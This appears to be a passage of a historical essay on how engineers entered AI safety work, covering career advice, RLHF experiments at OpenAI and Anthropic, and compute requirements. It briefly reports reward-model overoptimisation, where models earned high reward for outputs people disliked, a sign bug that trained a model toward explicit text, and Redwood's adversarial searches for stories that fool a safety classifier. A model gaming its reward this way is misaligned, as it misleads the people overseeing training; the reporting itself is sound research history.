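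Rahtz did all of this alone, so the method did not strictly require a separate engineer. The stronger argument for hiring one is that if debugging takes several times as long as writing the code, a scientist who does it alone will have much less time to choose and design experiments.

Rahtz thought the project had greatly improved his engineering but had done little for his research ability, which he had wanted to improve. He decided the harder part of research was coming up with ideas that were both interesting and feasible, and that reading papers and writing critiques of them might have been better practice. If he was right, Amodei's test of rebuilding a model from a recent paper is better for identifying people who would make good engineers than people who would make good scientists.

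By autumn 2018, Ziegler was doing this kind of work at OpenAI. He had prepared for his job interview by reproducing papers. He told Wiblin and Harris that the safety team was already trying to extend learning from human feedback to language, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* followed in 2019.

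## November 2018: advice to skip the PhD

On 2 November 2018, 80,000 Hours published its podcast interview with Ziegler and Olsson, and Olsson wrote a step-by-step guide to go with it. Both had left PhDs before becoming engineers at AI labs. They thought a good programmer could be ready to join a safety team within months. That March, Leike had said on the same podcast that anyone in a position to do a PhD should do one.

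### How Ziegler and Olsson got their jobs

Ziegler had planned to take the standard route of doing a PhD. He studied computer science at MIT, decided to work on AI safety, and got into Stanford's machine-learning PhD programme with almost no experience of the subject. He had done research in another field, where he helped to prove mathematically that a file system would never lose data.

He went on leave after two weeks. He told Wiblin and Harris that he had a lot of machine learning to catch up on and, more importantly, no idea of his own for a safety project that would make much difference. A medical scare that turned out to be a false alarm added to the stress. He took a couple of months to think, helped a little with a project at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, and decided to apply for engineering jobs.

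Amodei, who by then led OpenAI's safety team, sent Ziegler a list of about 50 key papers in deep reinforcement learning, compiled by Achiam. Over about six weeks, Ziegler and a housemate read 20 to 30 of them. They spent about an hour and a half reading each paper and half an hour discussing it, for a total of 40 to 60 hours. The more important part was coding a handful of the main algorithms, which took them two to ten days each. They tested each algorithm on an easy task, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, before trying Atari games.

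They stopped working on some of the algorithms as soon as those more or less worked. They kept working on one, PPO, until it nearly matched OpenAI's published version. They lost a week to a bug in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, that failed to pass back part of the signal a network learns from. Their scores were still too low until they copied small details of how OpenAI's code prepared the images from the game, which made more difference than fixing their own bugs had.

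OpenAI and MIRI both offered Ziegler a job. He chose OpenAI because he wanted to work on things he could test, using techniques close to those he expected people to use in the next couple of decades. In May 2018 he became the safety team's first research engineer. He no longer needed his own research agenda because the team had one, but he had to decide which team's agenda was the most promising.

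Olsson took longer. She spent three years on a PhD in computational neuroscience at New York University, found it solitary and slow, and left with a master's degree. In spring 2016 she wrote to Greg Brockman, an OpenAI founder she knew slightly from MIT. OpenAI happened to be hiring software engineers, and she got a job there after doing a trial project in her afternoons and evenings. She later moved to Google Brain.

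### Olsson's guide

In 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), Olsson set four conditions for applicants:

- a bachelor's degree in computer science or another technical subject, or comparable experience
- programming good enough to get through Google's interview for software engineers
- motivation to work on safety
- in most cases, readiness to live in or near San Francisco or in London

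Some safety teams had software jobs that required no machine learning, and anyone who met the conditions could apply for those straight away. Machine-learning jobs had the same conditions, but most programmers would need a few months of study first.

Olsson suggested first reading Rahtz's account of his reproduction, *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, to see whether the daily work appealed. It warns readers to expect to be stuck for several weeks at a time. The next step was an online course, taken for a few hours a week. People with jobs could ask their manager for time to learn machine learning and try it on one of the company's products.

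The main step was to choose a subfield that a particular lab worked on, read a few dozen of its key papers and reimplement the algorithms they relied on most. Olsson expected this to take at least 200 hours, or five full-time weeks, and longer for people with less experience. She told readers not to attempt new research at this stage or restrict themselves to safety, since they would learn more from well-known algorithms.

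She also wanted people to email the team they hoped to join before they started. The people she most often saw fail had set out to "get good at ML" and ended up reading a lot without being ready for any particular job. She thought that if they wrote down a plan and showed it to someone who did the work, they would often find that half of it was unnecessary.

### The argument for skipping the PhD

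Olsson and Ziegler were mostly giving practical advice, but their case for skipping the PhD depends on four claims:

- Engineers could already make progress on some safety questions.
- Most of what a machine-learning researcher does is engineering.
- A programmer can learn the necessary skills in months.
- People learn more in the job than they would in a PhD.

Someone who only wants to be a good engineer needs to know whether there is work to do and whether they can learn to do it. Someone who hopes to lead research eventually has more reason to care how much of research is engineering and how much the job teaches.

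### Work that was ready for engineers

Olsson said that some safety questions were "just ready to throw engineers on". She cited adversarial examples, which are images altered in ways that a person would barely notice but that make a neural network mislabel them. Researchers in that area agreed on what the questions were and how to approach them, so anyone who knew TensorFlow and could follow the papers could help design new attacks or defences.

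OpenAI's safety team also had plenty for engineers to do. Ziegler took over implementation work that Christiano and another scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had been doing, which gave them more time to think about how their methods should work.

Olsson qualified this claim. Many safety questions had no agreed methods yet, and she thought an engineer could do little about them until a researcher had worked out how to approach them. She didn't think anyone knew how to do that reliably.

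A question can also be ready for engineers without being very important. Olsson called slightly altered images a useful toy problem, but said they were not a realistic threat and the field would have to move on. She did not think her own technical work had made much difference yet. At OpenAI she had worked on Universe, software meant to let AI agents train on almost any computer game. Researchers never adopted it, partly because the games ran only in real time, which was much too slow for training.

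Still, the claim was true of enough work to create jobs, including on Ziegler's own team. A second research engineer had started two weeks before the interview, and a third was due to start the week after it. Ziegler thought that without him the team would have been an engineer short for at least half a year.

### Who was hiring

Nearly every organisation working on technical safety wanted engineers in late 2018. DeepMind was hiring for at least two teams, one on the safety of general AI and one on verifying that neural networks behave as intended. CHAI offered visiting posts of one to two years and was trying out several candidates. It would consider people with little machine-learning experience if they were strong in other ways. Ought, a small organisation that ran experiments on splitting hard questions into easier ones, wanted programmers interested in compilers and functional programming.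 Google had no safety team, but Olsson knew of junior researchers at industry labs who cared about long-term safety and had found related work outside a safety team.

Most of these teams wanted only a few people and stayed selective even when short of staff. Programmers often could not tell which jobs they had a chance of getting, and some who assumed they were not good enough turned out to be among the best applicants. 80,000 Hours expected ordinary research engineering jobs at the big labs to be more competitive than the safety ones. In February 2022 it added a note that the need for engineers seemed even greater.

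MIRI had the largest plans. MIRI (2017) was already advertising for "exceptional software engineers" to help it try out ideas in code. Its *2018 Update* (2018), published three weeks after the podcast, asked for people at the level of a "high-end Google programmer". Applicants did not need a PhD, a background in machine learning or research experience. Buck Shlegeris, who helped with recruitment, wanted to hire dozens of engineers but thought ten over the next year was more likely.

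Ziegler's six weeks of study would not have prepared someone for these jobs. MIRI was looking for new foundations for AI that did not depend on the usual methods of training neural networks, and much of its code was in Haskell, a functional programming language. It also kept most of its results secret, so applicants had little recent work to judge it by. MIRI accepted that this would make recruitment harder.

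MIRI put a lot of effort into recruiting. Its *2018 in review* (2019) lists eight all-expenses-paid workshops for computer scientists. One participant from that year joined full-time, four became interns, and about ten more had good prospects of joining within a year. MIRI also had $150,000 from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, for grants to support skilled people for three to six months while they retrained. It made two of these grants in 2018.

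MIRI hired more slowly than Shlegeris had hoped. By December 2019, it had added eight research staff in two years, counting both researchers and engineers, against a goal of about ten (MIRI, 2019). A year later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the project at the centre of its new research had "largely failed". He could not tell whether it failed because of poor implementation, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the theory. Some staff who had worked on the new research left.

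Demand for engineers was widespread, but an engineer who relied on someone else's research agenda was also taking a risk on that agenda. At MIRI, the risk was especially hard to assess from outside because so little of the research was public.

### How much of research is engineering

Ziegler guessed that researchers spend about 75% of their time on the same work as engineers. Taken literally, this is a strong argument for hiring engineers. A scientist who could hand over all the coding and experiments would have four times as long for reading and new ideas. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the scientist would have to explain the experiments and study the results.

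The argument that an engineer is three-quarters of the way to becoming a scientist is much weaker. The remaining quarter could easily be the hardest part to learn. Rahtz spent eight months reproducing a paper and found that it did little for his research ability.

Olsson divided the work into four kinds:

- ordinary software engineering, such as building a dashboard where researchers can follow their experiments
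- machine-learning implementation, such as turning an algorithm into working code
- research direction, which means choosing problems and approaches
- theory, such as proving a limit on what a system can learn

A research engineer mostly does implementation, but also does some ordinary programming and sometimes chooses research directions. Research scientists tend to be stronger at choosing directions and at theory. Olsson counted choosing and leading a research direction among the skills she did not yet have, though by then she had worked at two leading AI labs and was developing her own project with her manager's help.

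80,000 Hours has also warned that engineers have less influence over a team's goals. Ziegler did not find this at OpenAI, where he thought his ideas got about as much attention as they would if he were a scientist. He was new there, on a small team that badly wanted engineers, so his experience may not apply to larger labs.

### How long the skills take to learn

When Wiblin asked what fraction of software developers could make a similar move, Olsson said "most". She thought that machine learning was frustrating but not especially hard, and that the main obstacle was finding the time to retrain. Ziegler said he used only a small part of mathematics in his daily work, mainly basic probability, linear algebra and enough calculus to take gradients.

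Programming skill does not transfer completely, however, because machine-learning bugs are much harder to trace. Olsson thought the best preparation was work that rewarded trying things quickly. Tom Brown, one of the most successful research engineers she knew, had previously built websites for start-ups.

A couple of people whom Ziegler described as smart and good software engineers did trials with OpenAI's safety team and decided machine learning was too much of a pain. One of them went to MIRI instead.

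The six weeks in Ziegler's story were unusually intense. At 40 hours a week, they would have totaled 240 hours, but he and his housemate worked 12-hour days in some weeks, so the total was probably higher. Because they kept different hours, together they could code and debug for about 16 hours a day. Ziegler still arrived at OpenAI with gaps in his knowledge. He had covered some of the basics only superficially in his interviews, and he later wished he had spent more time on them.

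Other estimates were longer. One engineer who had recently moved into safety work told experienced programmers to allow two to eight months of full-time study to get a job on OpenAI's team. A later guide, *Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering*, gives a very rough total of 700 to 1,400 hours, which is 16 to 32 months at ten hours a week. Its writer had not yet become a research engineer and was mostly summarising other people's advice. The guide's total also covers seven stages of study, while Olsson's 200 hours start after the reader has learned the basics.

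At least one listener tried to copy Ziegler. *Reinforcement Learning with OpenAI's Spinning Up* describes 360 hours of part-time study over six months in 2020, with three months spent on prerequisites and then three on coding the main algorithms. The writer was pleased with the result but "still very much a beginner". This suggests that 200 hours is too low for someone starting from nothing, though it would be unfair to expect someone with a full-time job to progress as quickly as Ziegler.

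In *My AI safety independent research engineer path so far*, a developer with several years of senior experience describes a less successful attempt to switch careers. The developer set aside about six months for it in 2022, completed a machine-learning safety course, then put 453 hours into a single project in 2023, but was still working independently in 2024. Some of the reasons were personal, including the war in Ukraine, a move to another country and difficulty reading technical English quickly. The developer also blamed reading too much and coding too little, which Olsson had warned against.

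Ziegler and Olsson are weak evidence for what an ordinary programmer can do in a few months, because they are only two people and 80,000 Hours chose to interview them because they had succeeded. Ziegler had a strong computer science background and a place at Stanford, and the head of the team he wanted to join told him what to study. He said he had been lucky and did not think many people had tried the same thing. Olsson already had three years of graduate research behind her. She thought her career would have looked different if she had left her PhD in another year, when OpenAI might not have been hiring.

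Ryan Carey, a safety researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute who sometimes coached people for 80,000 Hours, gave a more cautious version of the advice. In *Ryan Carey on how to transition from being a software engineer*, he says that someone with a couple of years at Google and an interest in AI has a fair chance of a research engineering job at a top industry lab, and someone from a less prestigious company has a fair chance at a top academic lab. He warns people not to quit their jobs unless they could easily find another. Ziegler read this advice and agreed.

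### Whether the job teaches more than a PhD

Olsson and Ziegler both told Wiblin and Harris that they were learning more at work than they would have in a PhD. But neither had spent long on a PhD in machine learning, since Ziegler left after two weeks and Olsson's was in neuroscience. They could report that their jobs taught them a lot about engineering, but they had little basis for judging how much a good machine-learning supervisor would have taught them about choosing research questions.

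What people learn at work also depends on who is there to teach them. Olsson had a manager who gave her the research guidance she wanted, but she said a shortage of mentors was the main limit on her team. Its experienced members were already spending as much time training others as they wanted to. A programmer who joined a team like that as one of several new engineers might get much less help than she did.

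Neither was against PhDs in general. Olsson recommended one to people who needed to work closely with a supervisor of very sharp research judgement, and a one-year residency to those who could manage with less. Ziegler would have considered going back if he had research questions of his own and thought a university was the right place to pursue them. He also thought it was hard to learn research and AI safety at the same time, because safety had so few established methods. Leike had given much the same reason for learning to do research in ordinary machine learning before turning to safety. Christiano had done a PhD in theoretical computer science before moving into safety, and Olsson expected that route to work well for others.

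Olsson mainly objected to starting a PhD without a purpose. She compared a university to a hackerspace, a shared workshop that is useful to people who arrive with a project but frustrating otherwise. She had gone straight into her own PhD without a clear goal, and advised others to first do work that nobody had planned for them. A year or two as an engineer on a research team could provide that experience. Ziegler felt much better prepared for a PhD after a few months at OpenAI than when he had started one.

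## 2019 to 2022: language-model experiments and the software they required

In September 2019, Ziegler and seven colleagues applied preference learning to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They trained a language model rather than a game-playing agent. The model was a version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had already trained to predict the next word on web pages, and it had 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network.

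The model had four tasks. In two, it continued a passage from a book, either in a happy tone or with vivid physical description. In the other two, it summarised news articles or Reddit posts. Contractors read four outputs at a time and picked the best, and a reward model learned to predict their choices, much as one had earlier with clips of Atari games.

For the book passages, after only 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Collecting 20,000 comparisons instead made no clear difference.

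The summaries took 60,000 comparisons and went less well, because the model mostly learned to copy whole sentences, which it did 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. The contractors still preferred its Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time. The researchers had told them to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and a copied sentence is easy to check for accuracy. The researchers agreed with each other on the best of four outputs about 60% of the time, but with the contractors less than half the time.

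### The penalty and the sign error

A reward model that has only seen ordinary English can give high scores to nonsense. When the team trained a model with nothing to hold it back, it wrote things like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". They therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the model's text and $r$ is the reward model's score. The fraction compares the probability $\pi$ that the model in training would write that text with the probability $\rho$ that the original model would. $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for drifting from the original model.

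If the new model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain summary, the logarithm of that ratio is about 6.9. The team set $\beta$ to 0.1 for news articles, so the penalty is 0.69. They had scaled the reward model so that its scores for the original model's outputs had a standard deviation of 1. The summary therefore has to score about two-thirds of a standard deviation higher to offset the penalty.

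A small change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, so the model was trained to produce the text people would rate lowest. This would normally have led to gibberish, but the same mistake also reversed the sign of the penalty, and the model's English stayed fluent. Because the instructions told contractors to give very low ratings to anything sexually explicit, the model soon produced nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested giving contractors a way to stop a run, like the cord that Toyota's factory workers can pull to halt the production line.

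Most of the team's other complaints were about software. Their program collected comparisons, retrained the reward model and trained the language model at the same time. It paused whenever the contractors fell behind, and it retrained the reward model 19 times in a run. A bug in any part broke the whole process, and to find it the team often had to switch to a simpler version that ran each part alone. The contractors also had to return their work so quickly that poor answers could reach the reward model before anyone noticed. The team decided to collect comparisons in large batches in future.

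### Summarising Reddit posts

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues did this with larger models, of 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Contractors spent thousands of hours making 64,832 comparisons between pairs of summaries.

Much of the effort went into training and managing the contractors. The team built its own labelling website, trained each contractor on examples the researchers had already judged, answered questions in a shared chat room and held office hours. It also dropped the worst performers. By the end, contractors agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%).

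The results were much better than in 2019. Contractors preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to those written by Reddit users 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large that had only been trained to imitate people's summaries. It was about 65% for the 6.7-billion-parameter model, even after the researchers adjusted for the greater length of its summaries. That model also wrote good summaries of news articles, although it had been trained to summarise only Reddit posts.

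As the researchers relaxed the penalty and trained harder, people's opinion of the summaries first rose and then fell, until the reward model was giving its highest scores to summaries that people disliked. Ibarz and colleagues had seen the same thing in Atari games when they stopped updating the reward model.

The reinforcement-learning run for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days, meaning 320 days on one graphics processor or five days on 64. Rahtz's whole eight-month project had used about 18. Before that run, the team had tried at least seven learning rates for the reward model and three to ten random seeds. The team also could not afford to collect an equal amount of human-written summaries, which would have shown whether comparisons were the better use of contractors' time.

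### GPT-3 and InstructGPT

In 2020 OpenAI also released GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, over 200 times as many as the model in the 2019 experiments. It could do a wide range of tasks given a few examples, but OpenAI had trained it to continue text rather than follow instructions. In one example that OpenAI's researchers selected, they asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, and it produced more story ideas instead.

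Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used preference learning to fix this and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to some of roughly 13,000 prompts and ranked the model's answers to 33,000. The model was then trained on another 31,000 prompts, with its answers scored only by a reward model trained on those rankings.

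People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should come only from a given text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. However, it was no less biased than GPT-3, and it usually followed even harmful instructions.

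Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is the computation done in a day by a machine that performs a thousand trillion calculations a second. The final InstructGPT run took 60, or 1.6% as much. A safety team could therefore change the behaviour of one of the world's largest models with a small fraction of the computation originally used to train it, provided that someone gave the team the model and the training software.

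Training the reward model still needed care. To save time, each contractor ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, every answer came up many times in one pass through the data, and the reward model memorised them. Keeping all the pairs from a prompt together solved this. The model then had to process each answer only once, and it predicted people's choices more accurately. A reward model with 175 billion parameters tended to be unstable, so the team used one with 6 billion.

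### Anthropic's assistant

Anthropic's safety researchers trained their own models. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), contractors held open-ended conversations, mostly with a 52-billion-parameter model, and chose the better of two replies at each turn. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as helping with a bank robbery, and chose the worse reply.

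The team collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. For the last five weeks, they retrained the reward model and the assistant from scratch roughly once a week and gave the new version to the contractors. This improved both the assistant and the data, but it required the whole process to work every week.

Asking for the worse reply was a mistake. The reward model's training data showed many ways to handle a harmful request badly and few ways to handle it well, which made it harder to train an assistant that was both helpful and harmless. Bai and colleagues advised others to ask for the better reply. The flaw was in the experiment's design, and better code would not have prevented it.

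Their most important result for careers was that small models did worse on standard tests of ability after this training, while models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did as well or better. A team that could only train small models would have concluded that safety training makes models less capable. Bai and colleagues drew this lesson themselves, writing that models near the state of the art "may have been necessary". If they were right, only teams with the engineers to run large models could study some safety questions. Bai and colleagues also had stability problems, and thought that people with more experience of reinforcement learning on large models could do better. The improvement in large models also raised the question of whether such safety work was speeding up AI in general.

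### Redwood's search for rare failures

All of these projects measured a model's average behavior, but Redwood Research wanted to know whether training could prevent every serious failure. For *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), its researchers chose a simple test in which a language model continues a story and must never write that someone gets hurt. They trained a separate classifier to detect injuries and used it to filter the model's output.

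Testing on random stories is a poor way to find rare failures. To be 95% confident that a classifier fails less than once in 100,000 stories, a tester has to check about 300,000 random stories without finding a failure. Redwood instead looked for stories that would fool the classifier, added them to its training data, retrained it and searched again. This adversarial training did not make the classifier worse on ordinary stories. The researchers presented it as a first project and hoped others would make the method robust.

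For this project, Redwood needed a story generator, a classifier, a dataset of labelled stories and a process for repeated attacks and retraining. It did not need a model the size of GPT-3, and the work took less computing than InstructGPT, but it was still mostly writing software and collecting data.

### How much memory a run needs

The rest of the engineering was needed because the models were large. RLHF keeps four networks in memory at once: the policy, the value network, the reward model and a copy of the original model. For Stiennon and colleagues' larger model, each of the four had 6.7 billion parameters.

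A network in training needs about 16 bytes of memory for each parameter. The parameter takes 4 bytes at the precision Stiennon and colleagues used. Its gradient, which the program uses to update it, takes another 4. Adam, the training algorithm, keeps two running averages of past gradients, which together take 8. A network that only produces outputs needs just 2 bytes per parameter if the programmer stores it at lower precision.

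| Network | What it does | Bytes per parameter | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the summaries | 16 | 107.2 GB |
| Value network | Predicts the reward while a summary is still unfinished | 16 | 107.2 GB |
| Reward model (frozen) | Scores finished summaries | 2 | 13.4 GB |
| Original model (frozen) | Provides the probabilities for the penalty | 2 | 13.4 GB |

The total is about 241 GB, so a team with 32 GB graphics processors would need at least eight. Eight hold 256 GB, which leaves under 2 GB on each for activations, the intermediate results a network has to keep during training. The team would want more processors, or would have to save memory by recalculating some of these results instead of storing them.

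By the same arithmetic, the 2019 experiments needed only about 15 GB of memory, because the model was smaller and the policy and value network were still one network. InstructGPT needed about 3,260 GB, or just over 100 such processors. It would have needed 6,300 GB if the reward model and value network had also had 175 billion parameters, so using smaller ones roughly halved the memory required.

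### Splitting a model across processors

The simplest way to train a model on several processors is to put a full copy of it on each. Each processor computes gradients on a different share of the examples, then the processors average their gradients and apply the same update to every copy. This speeds up training, but it doesn't work for a model too big to fit in one processor's memory.

The next step is to avoid storing the same data on all eight processors. One method, ZeRO Stage 2, keeps all the parameters on every processor but divides the gradients and Adam's running averages among them. In the example above, each processor would hold the full 4 bytes for the parameter and an eighth of the other 12, for a total of 5.5 bytes per parameter. The two networks in training would then take about 74 GB on every processor, still more than twice the capacity of a 32 GB processor.

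So the programmer has to divide the parameters as well. One way is to put the first few layers on one processor and the next few on another, with each processor passing its results to the next. Later processors sit idle until results reach them, so the program splits the work into small pieces to keep them busy. Another way is to divide every layer, so that each processor does part of each calculation. The processors then have to exchange results at every layer, and a slow connection can leave them waiting most of the time.

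RLHF makes training across many processors harder because the same program has to generate text and train on it. It generates text one word or part of a word at a time but trains on whole batches at once, so an arrangement of processors that suits one task may be slow for the other. If a single processor fails, the run usually stops, so the program has to save its progress regularly in order to restart. Few of these problems have anything to do with human preferences, and a scientist who had only worked on models that fit on one processor would probably never have had to learn how to solve them.

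### Who did the work

None of OpenAI's three papers on language models divides its authors into scientists and engineers, and the credits make it hard to tell who was an engineer. On the 2019 paper, Ziegler, the safety team's first research engineer, was listed first and shared equal credit with Nisan Stiennon. The summarisation paper listed its first four authors, including Ziegler and Stiennon, in random order. Two more people worked on it full-time for most of the project, and Christiano led the team.

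In their acknowledgements, Stiennon and colleagues thanked four people outside the team for training and evaluating the original models, six by name for computing infrastructure, and Scott Gray for writing fast code for graphics processors. The paper by Ouyang and colleagues had 20 authors, nine of them listed as primary. It thanked another ten people for infrastructure, including Ziegler, as well as OpenAI's entire supercomputing team.

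A safety team at OpenAI could thus rely on engineers whose main job was not safety, while an independent group had to hire its own engineers or work without them. Anthropic was a whole company built around this kind of work. Its assistant paper lists 31 authors, including Olsson, who had left Google Brain, and Tom Brown, the engineer she had praised in 2018.

Author lists are weak evidence for the exact balance between science and engineering, because they do not record hours and companies have different customs about who counts as an author. They do show that by 2022 a leading safety experiment took dozens of people, many of whom worked on the supporting software rather than the research question.

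### Small choices in the code

In 2024 a small group finally reproduced the summarisation results in public, using openly available models of 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Their paper, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch et al., 2024), lists 25 details that someone repeating the work would have to get right. Huang led the project, and the others checked early design choices, analysed results, made figures or advised.

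Programs process texts in batches of equal length, so they fill up the short ones with a padding marker, which the model ignores in training. Many programmers also use this marker for the end of a text. The model then ignores the end of the text too, so it often fails to learn when to stop and keeps writing after the summary should have ended.

The reward model had a related problem. It learned to score a summary only at the end marker, so the score it gave a summary without one was meaningless. Huang and colleagues gave every such summary a score of −1. They had to infer from OpenAI's code and the behaviour of its model that the original team had probably done the same.

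Dropout, which had caused one of Rahtz's bugs, causes trouble here as well. PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm, compares the probability the model now assigns to a piece of text with the probability it assigned when it generated that text. Before any training, the two should be identical. Dropout makes them differ at random and also makes the penalty unreliable, so Huang and colleagues turned it off.

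Reward whitening, another optional step, rescales the rewards in each batch to a standard spread. Models trained with it wrote shorter summaries and won fewer comparisons, but when Huang and colleagues compared summaries of similar length, the difference in win rate largely disappeared. A researcher who did not check length could easily have concluded that whitening made the summaries worse.

Other details hardly mattered. Putting the padding before the text instead of after it changed the 6.9-billion-parameter reward model's average score by about 0.0005. A newcomer cannot know in advance which details matter.

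Even with all of this in place, two of the four runs with the smallest model went wrong, though the runs were meant to differ only in their random seed. These two earned higher reward than the others, but their summaries ran words together without spaces. GPT-3.5, which served as the judge, preferred them to human-written summaries less than 20% of the time, compared with almost 80% for the best 6.9-billion-parameter model. Because the judge was a language model and may favour longer summaries, these figures are not directly comparable with those from OpenAI's contractors.

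### How much easier it is now

Some of the relief has come from simpler methods. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov and colleagues did away with the separate reward model and with reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, takes pairs of answers that people have already compared. It raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, both relative to the original model:

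$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\rho(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\rho(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y_c$ is the answer people chose, $y_r$ is the one they rejected, and $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The program needs only the network being trained and one frozen copy. For 6.7 billion parameters, these take about 121 GB of memory, half as much as before, and the model doesn't have to generate any text during training.

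DPO matched or beat RLHF in Rafailov and colleagues' own tests on summaries and short dialogues. But Huang and colleagues found that, at all three model sizes, DPO was worse than an ordinary reward model at predicting which of two new summaries people would prefer. A team may still want RLHF, and a team that studies how RLHF goes wrong has to run it.

Free libraries now provide most of the code needed to split a model. Huang and colleagues used DeepSpeed to divide up memory and Accelerate to run their code on several processors, and did not have to write either. TRL, a library from the company Hugging Face, provides training code for methods such as DPO. Huang and colleagues still had to make some decisions themselves. Even with machines that had eight H100 processors, which have far more memory than the ones in the example above, they had to move the largest model's two frozen networks into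 the computers' ordinary memory.

With a hosted training service, the customer sends examples and settings, the company trains the model on its own machines, and the customer gets access to the finished model. Someone with modest programming skills can use such a service to run an experiment that changes only the training data. These services are less useful to researchers who want to change the training algorithm or examine the network while it learns, because many don't allow either.

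By 2026, a small team doesn't need most of the distributed software that OpenAI and Anthropic needed, as long as the libraries support its models and methods. It still has to choose what to compare, notice when a model gets worse even though its reward is rising, and work out whether the cause is the data, the settings or the random seed. Research on the largest models still requires infrastructure work, and OpenAI's adverts for alignment researchers list work on research infrastructure among the duties.

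## 2021 to 2022: labs say engineers are what they lack

In November 2021 Andy Jones, an engineer at Anthropic, published *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* on the EA Forum and on LessWrong, another discussion site that many safety researchers read. He wrote that a shortage of great engineers was holding back Anthropic's safety work. The company also wanted more researchers and operations staff, but it needed engineers most, and people at several other safety organisations had told him the same. This was a stronger claim than Olsson and Ziegler had made in 2018, when they argued that engineers could be useful.

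### Why Anthropic needed engineers

Jones began with GPT-3, which OpenAI had released the year before. He thought that GPT-3, though not dangerous in itself, might already have some of the problems people feared in much more powerful systems, and that solutions that worked on GPT-3 might also work on those systems. If so, safety researchers could run experiments on a real model instead of only predicting what might go wrong.

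Those experiments needed a lot of custom software. Jones put the projects at hundreds of thousands to millions of lines of code. Few people in AI safety had learned to work on software of that size before mid-2020, and Jones said the shortage was noticeable when Anthropic tried to recruit.

The argument applied best to labs that trained their own large models. Redwood's work on rare failures did not need a model as big as GPT-3. When DeepMind advertised jobs on two safety teams in May 2022, it told research engineers that many projects on one of the teams used smaller models, which were less of an engineering challenge.

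### The library test

Jones gave readers a test: anyone who could write a substantial pull request for a major machine-learning library, such as PyTorch, should apply to a safety lab straight away. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared codebase, which its maintainers review before accepting. To pass, readers only had to believe that they could add a feature or fix a serious bug with a few weeks' work, or that they could reach that level after a month or two of effort. Jones liked the test because it was close to what he and his colleagues did all day.

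Jones also asked people he met in person for their thoughts on AI and the future, hoping for a nuanced answer. One reader objected that this would select for good speakers. Jones replied that the question was meant for engineers to try on themselves, and declined to discuss how Anthropic ran its interviews.

Every engineer at Anthropic had been a great software engineer before moving into safety and was easy to get on with, and these were the only firm requirements. Experience with distributed systems (programs that run across many machines) or numerical software helped, as did caring about AI safety, being comfortable reading machine-learning papers, or having a rare speciality such as security. Some engineers had only one of these advantages, or none. When a developer who knew almost no machine learning asked how far off he was, Jones guessed that someone who already knew calculus, linear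 algebra and probability would need a few months of full-time study.

Readers complained that "great" was vague. Jones answered that when he and other engineers tried to define it more precisely, they lost sight of what they were looking for, because so much of the skill was tacit. Another reader pointed out that you cannot propose a useful change to a library without knowing its shortcomings, and suggested that labs publish a hard sample problem instead. That would have been fairer to an excellent database engineer who had never used PyTorch and didn't know what needed fixing.

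### Were researcher and engineer still separate jobs?

Jones thought many engineers wrongly imagined that researchers at a lab wrote quick prototypes and passed them to engineers to clean up. This put them off engineering jobs, so they applied for research jobs, where employers judged them on their weaker skills. In his view the old division no longer worked, because even a prototype now took serious engineering. Anthropic did not sharply distinguish the two jobs, and he saw the distinction fading at every industrial lab he knew.

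He supported this with a few anecdotes. The GPT-3 paper's first two authors were engineers. Some of the purest engineers at Anthropic spent weeks trying changes to the design of models and studying graphs of how models improved during training. One of its purest researchers spent a week rewriting the protocol that programs use to call one another across machines. The new hire who most excited the staff was an engineer who built computing clusters for universities as a hobby.

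People in the anecdotes cross between engineering and research in both directions, but Jones could still tell who was mainly an engineer and who was mainly a researcher. Hiring criteria were also changing more slowly than the work. DeepMind called the boundaries between its roles "blurry" and mentioned a recent paper whose last author, usually the senior person on a project, was a research engineer. It still expected scientists to have more research experience and more papers, and software engineers to be better at building large programs collaboratively, with research engineers in between. It was willing in principle to hire a scientist without a PhD who had comparable research skill, but did not expect to find one.

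### How advisers and other employers responded

The post led a software engineer on LessWrong, who had been unable to choose between the scientist and engineer routes, to lean towards engineering. He wrote that engineering seemed to be where the shortage was and was easier to enter.

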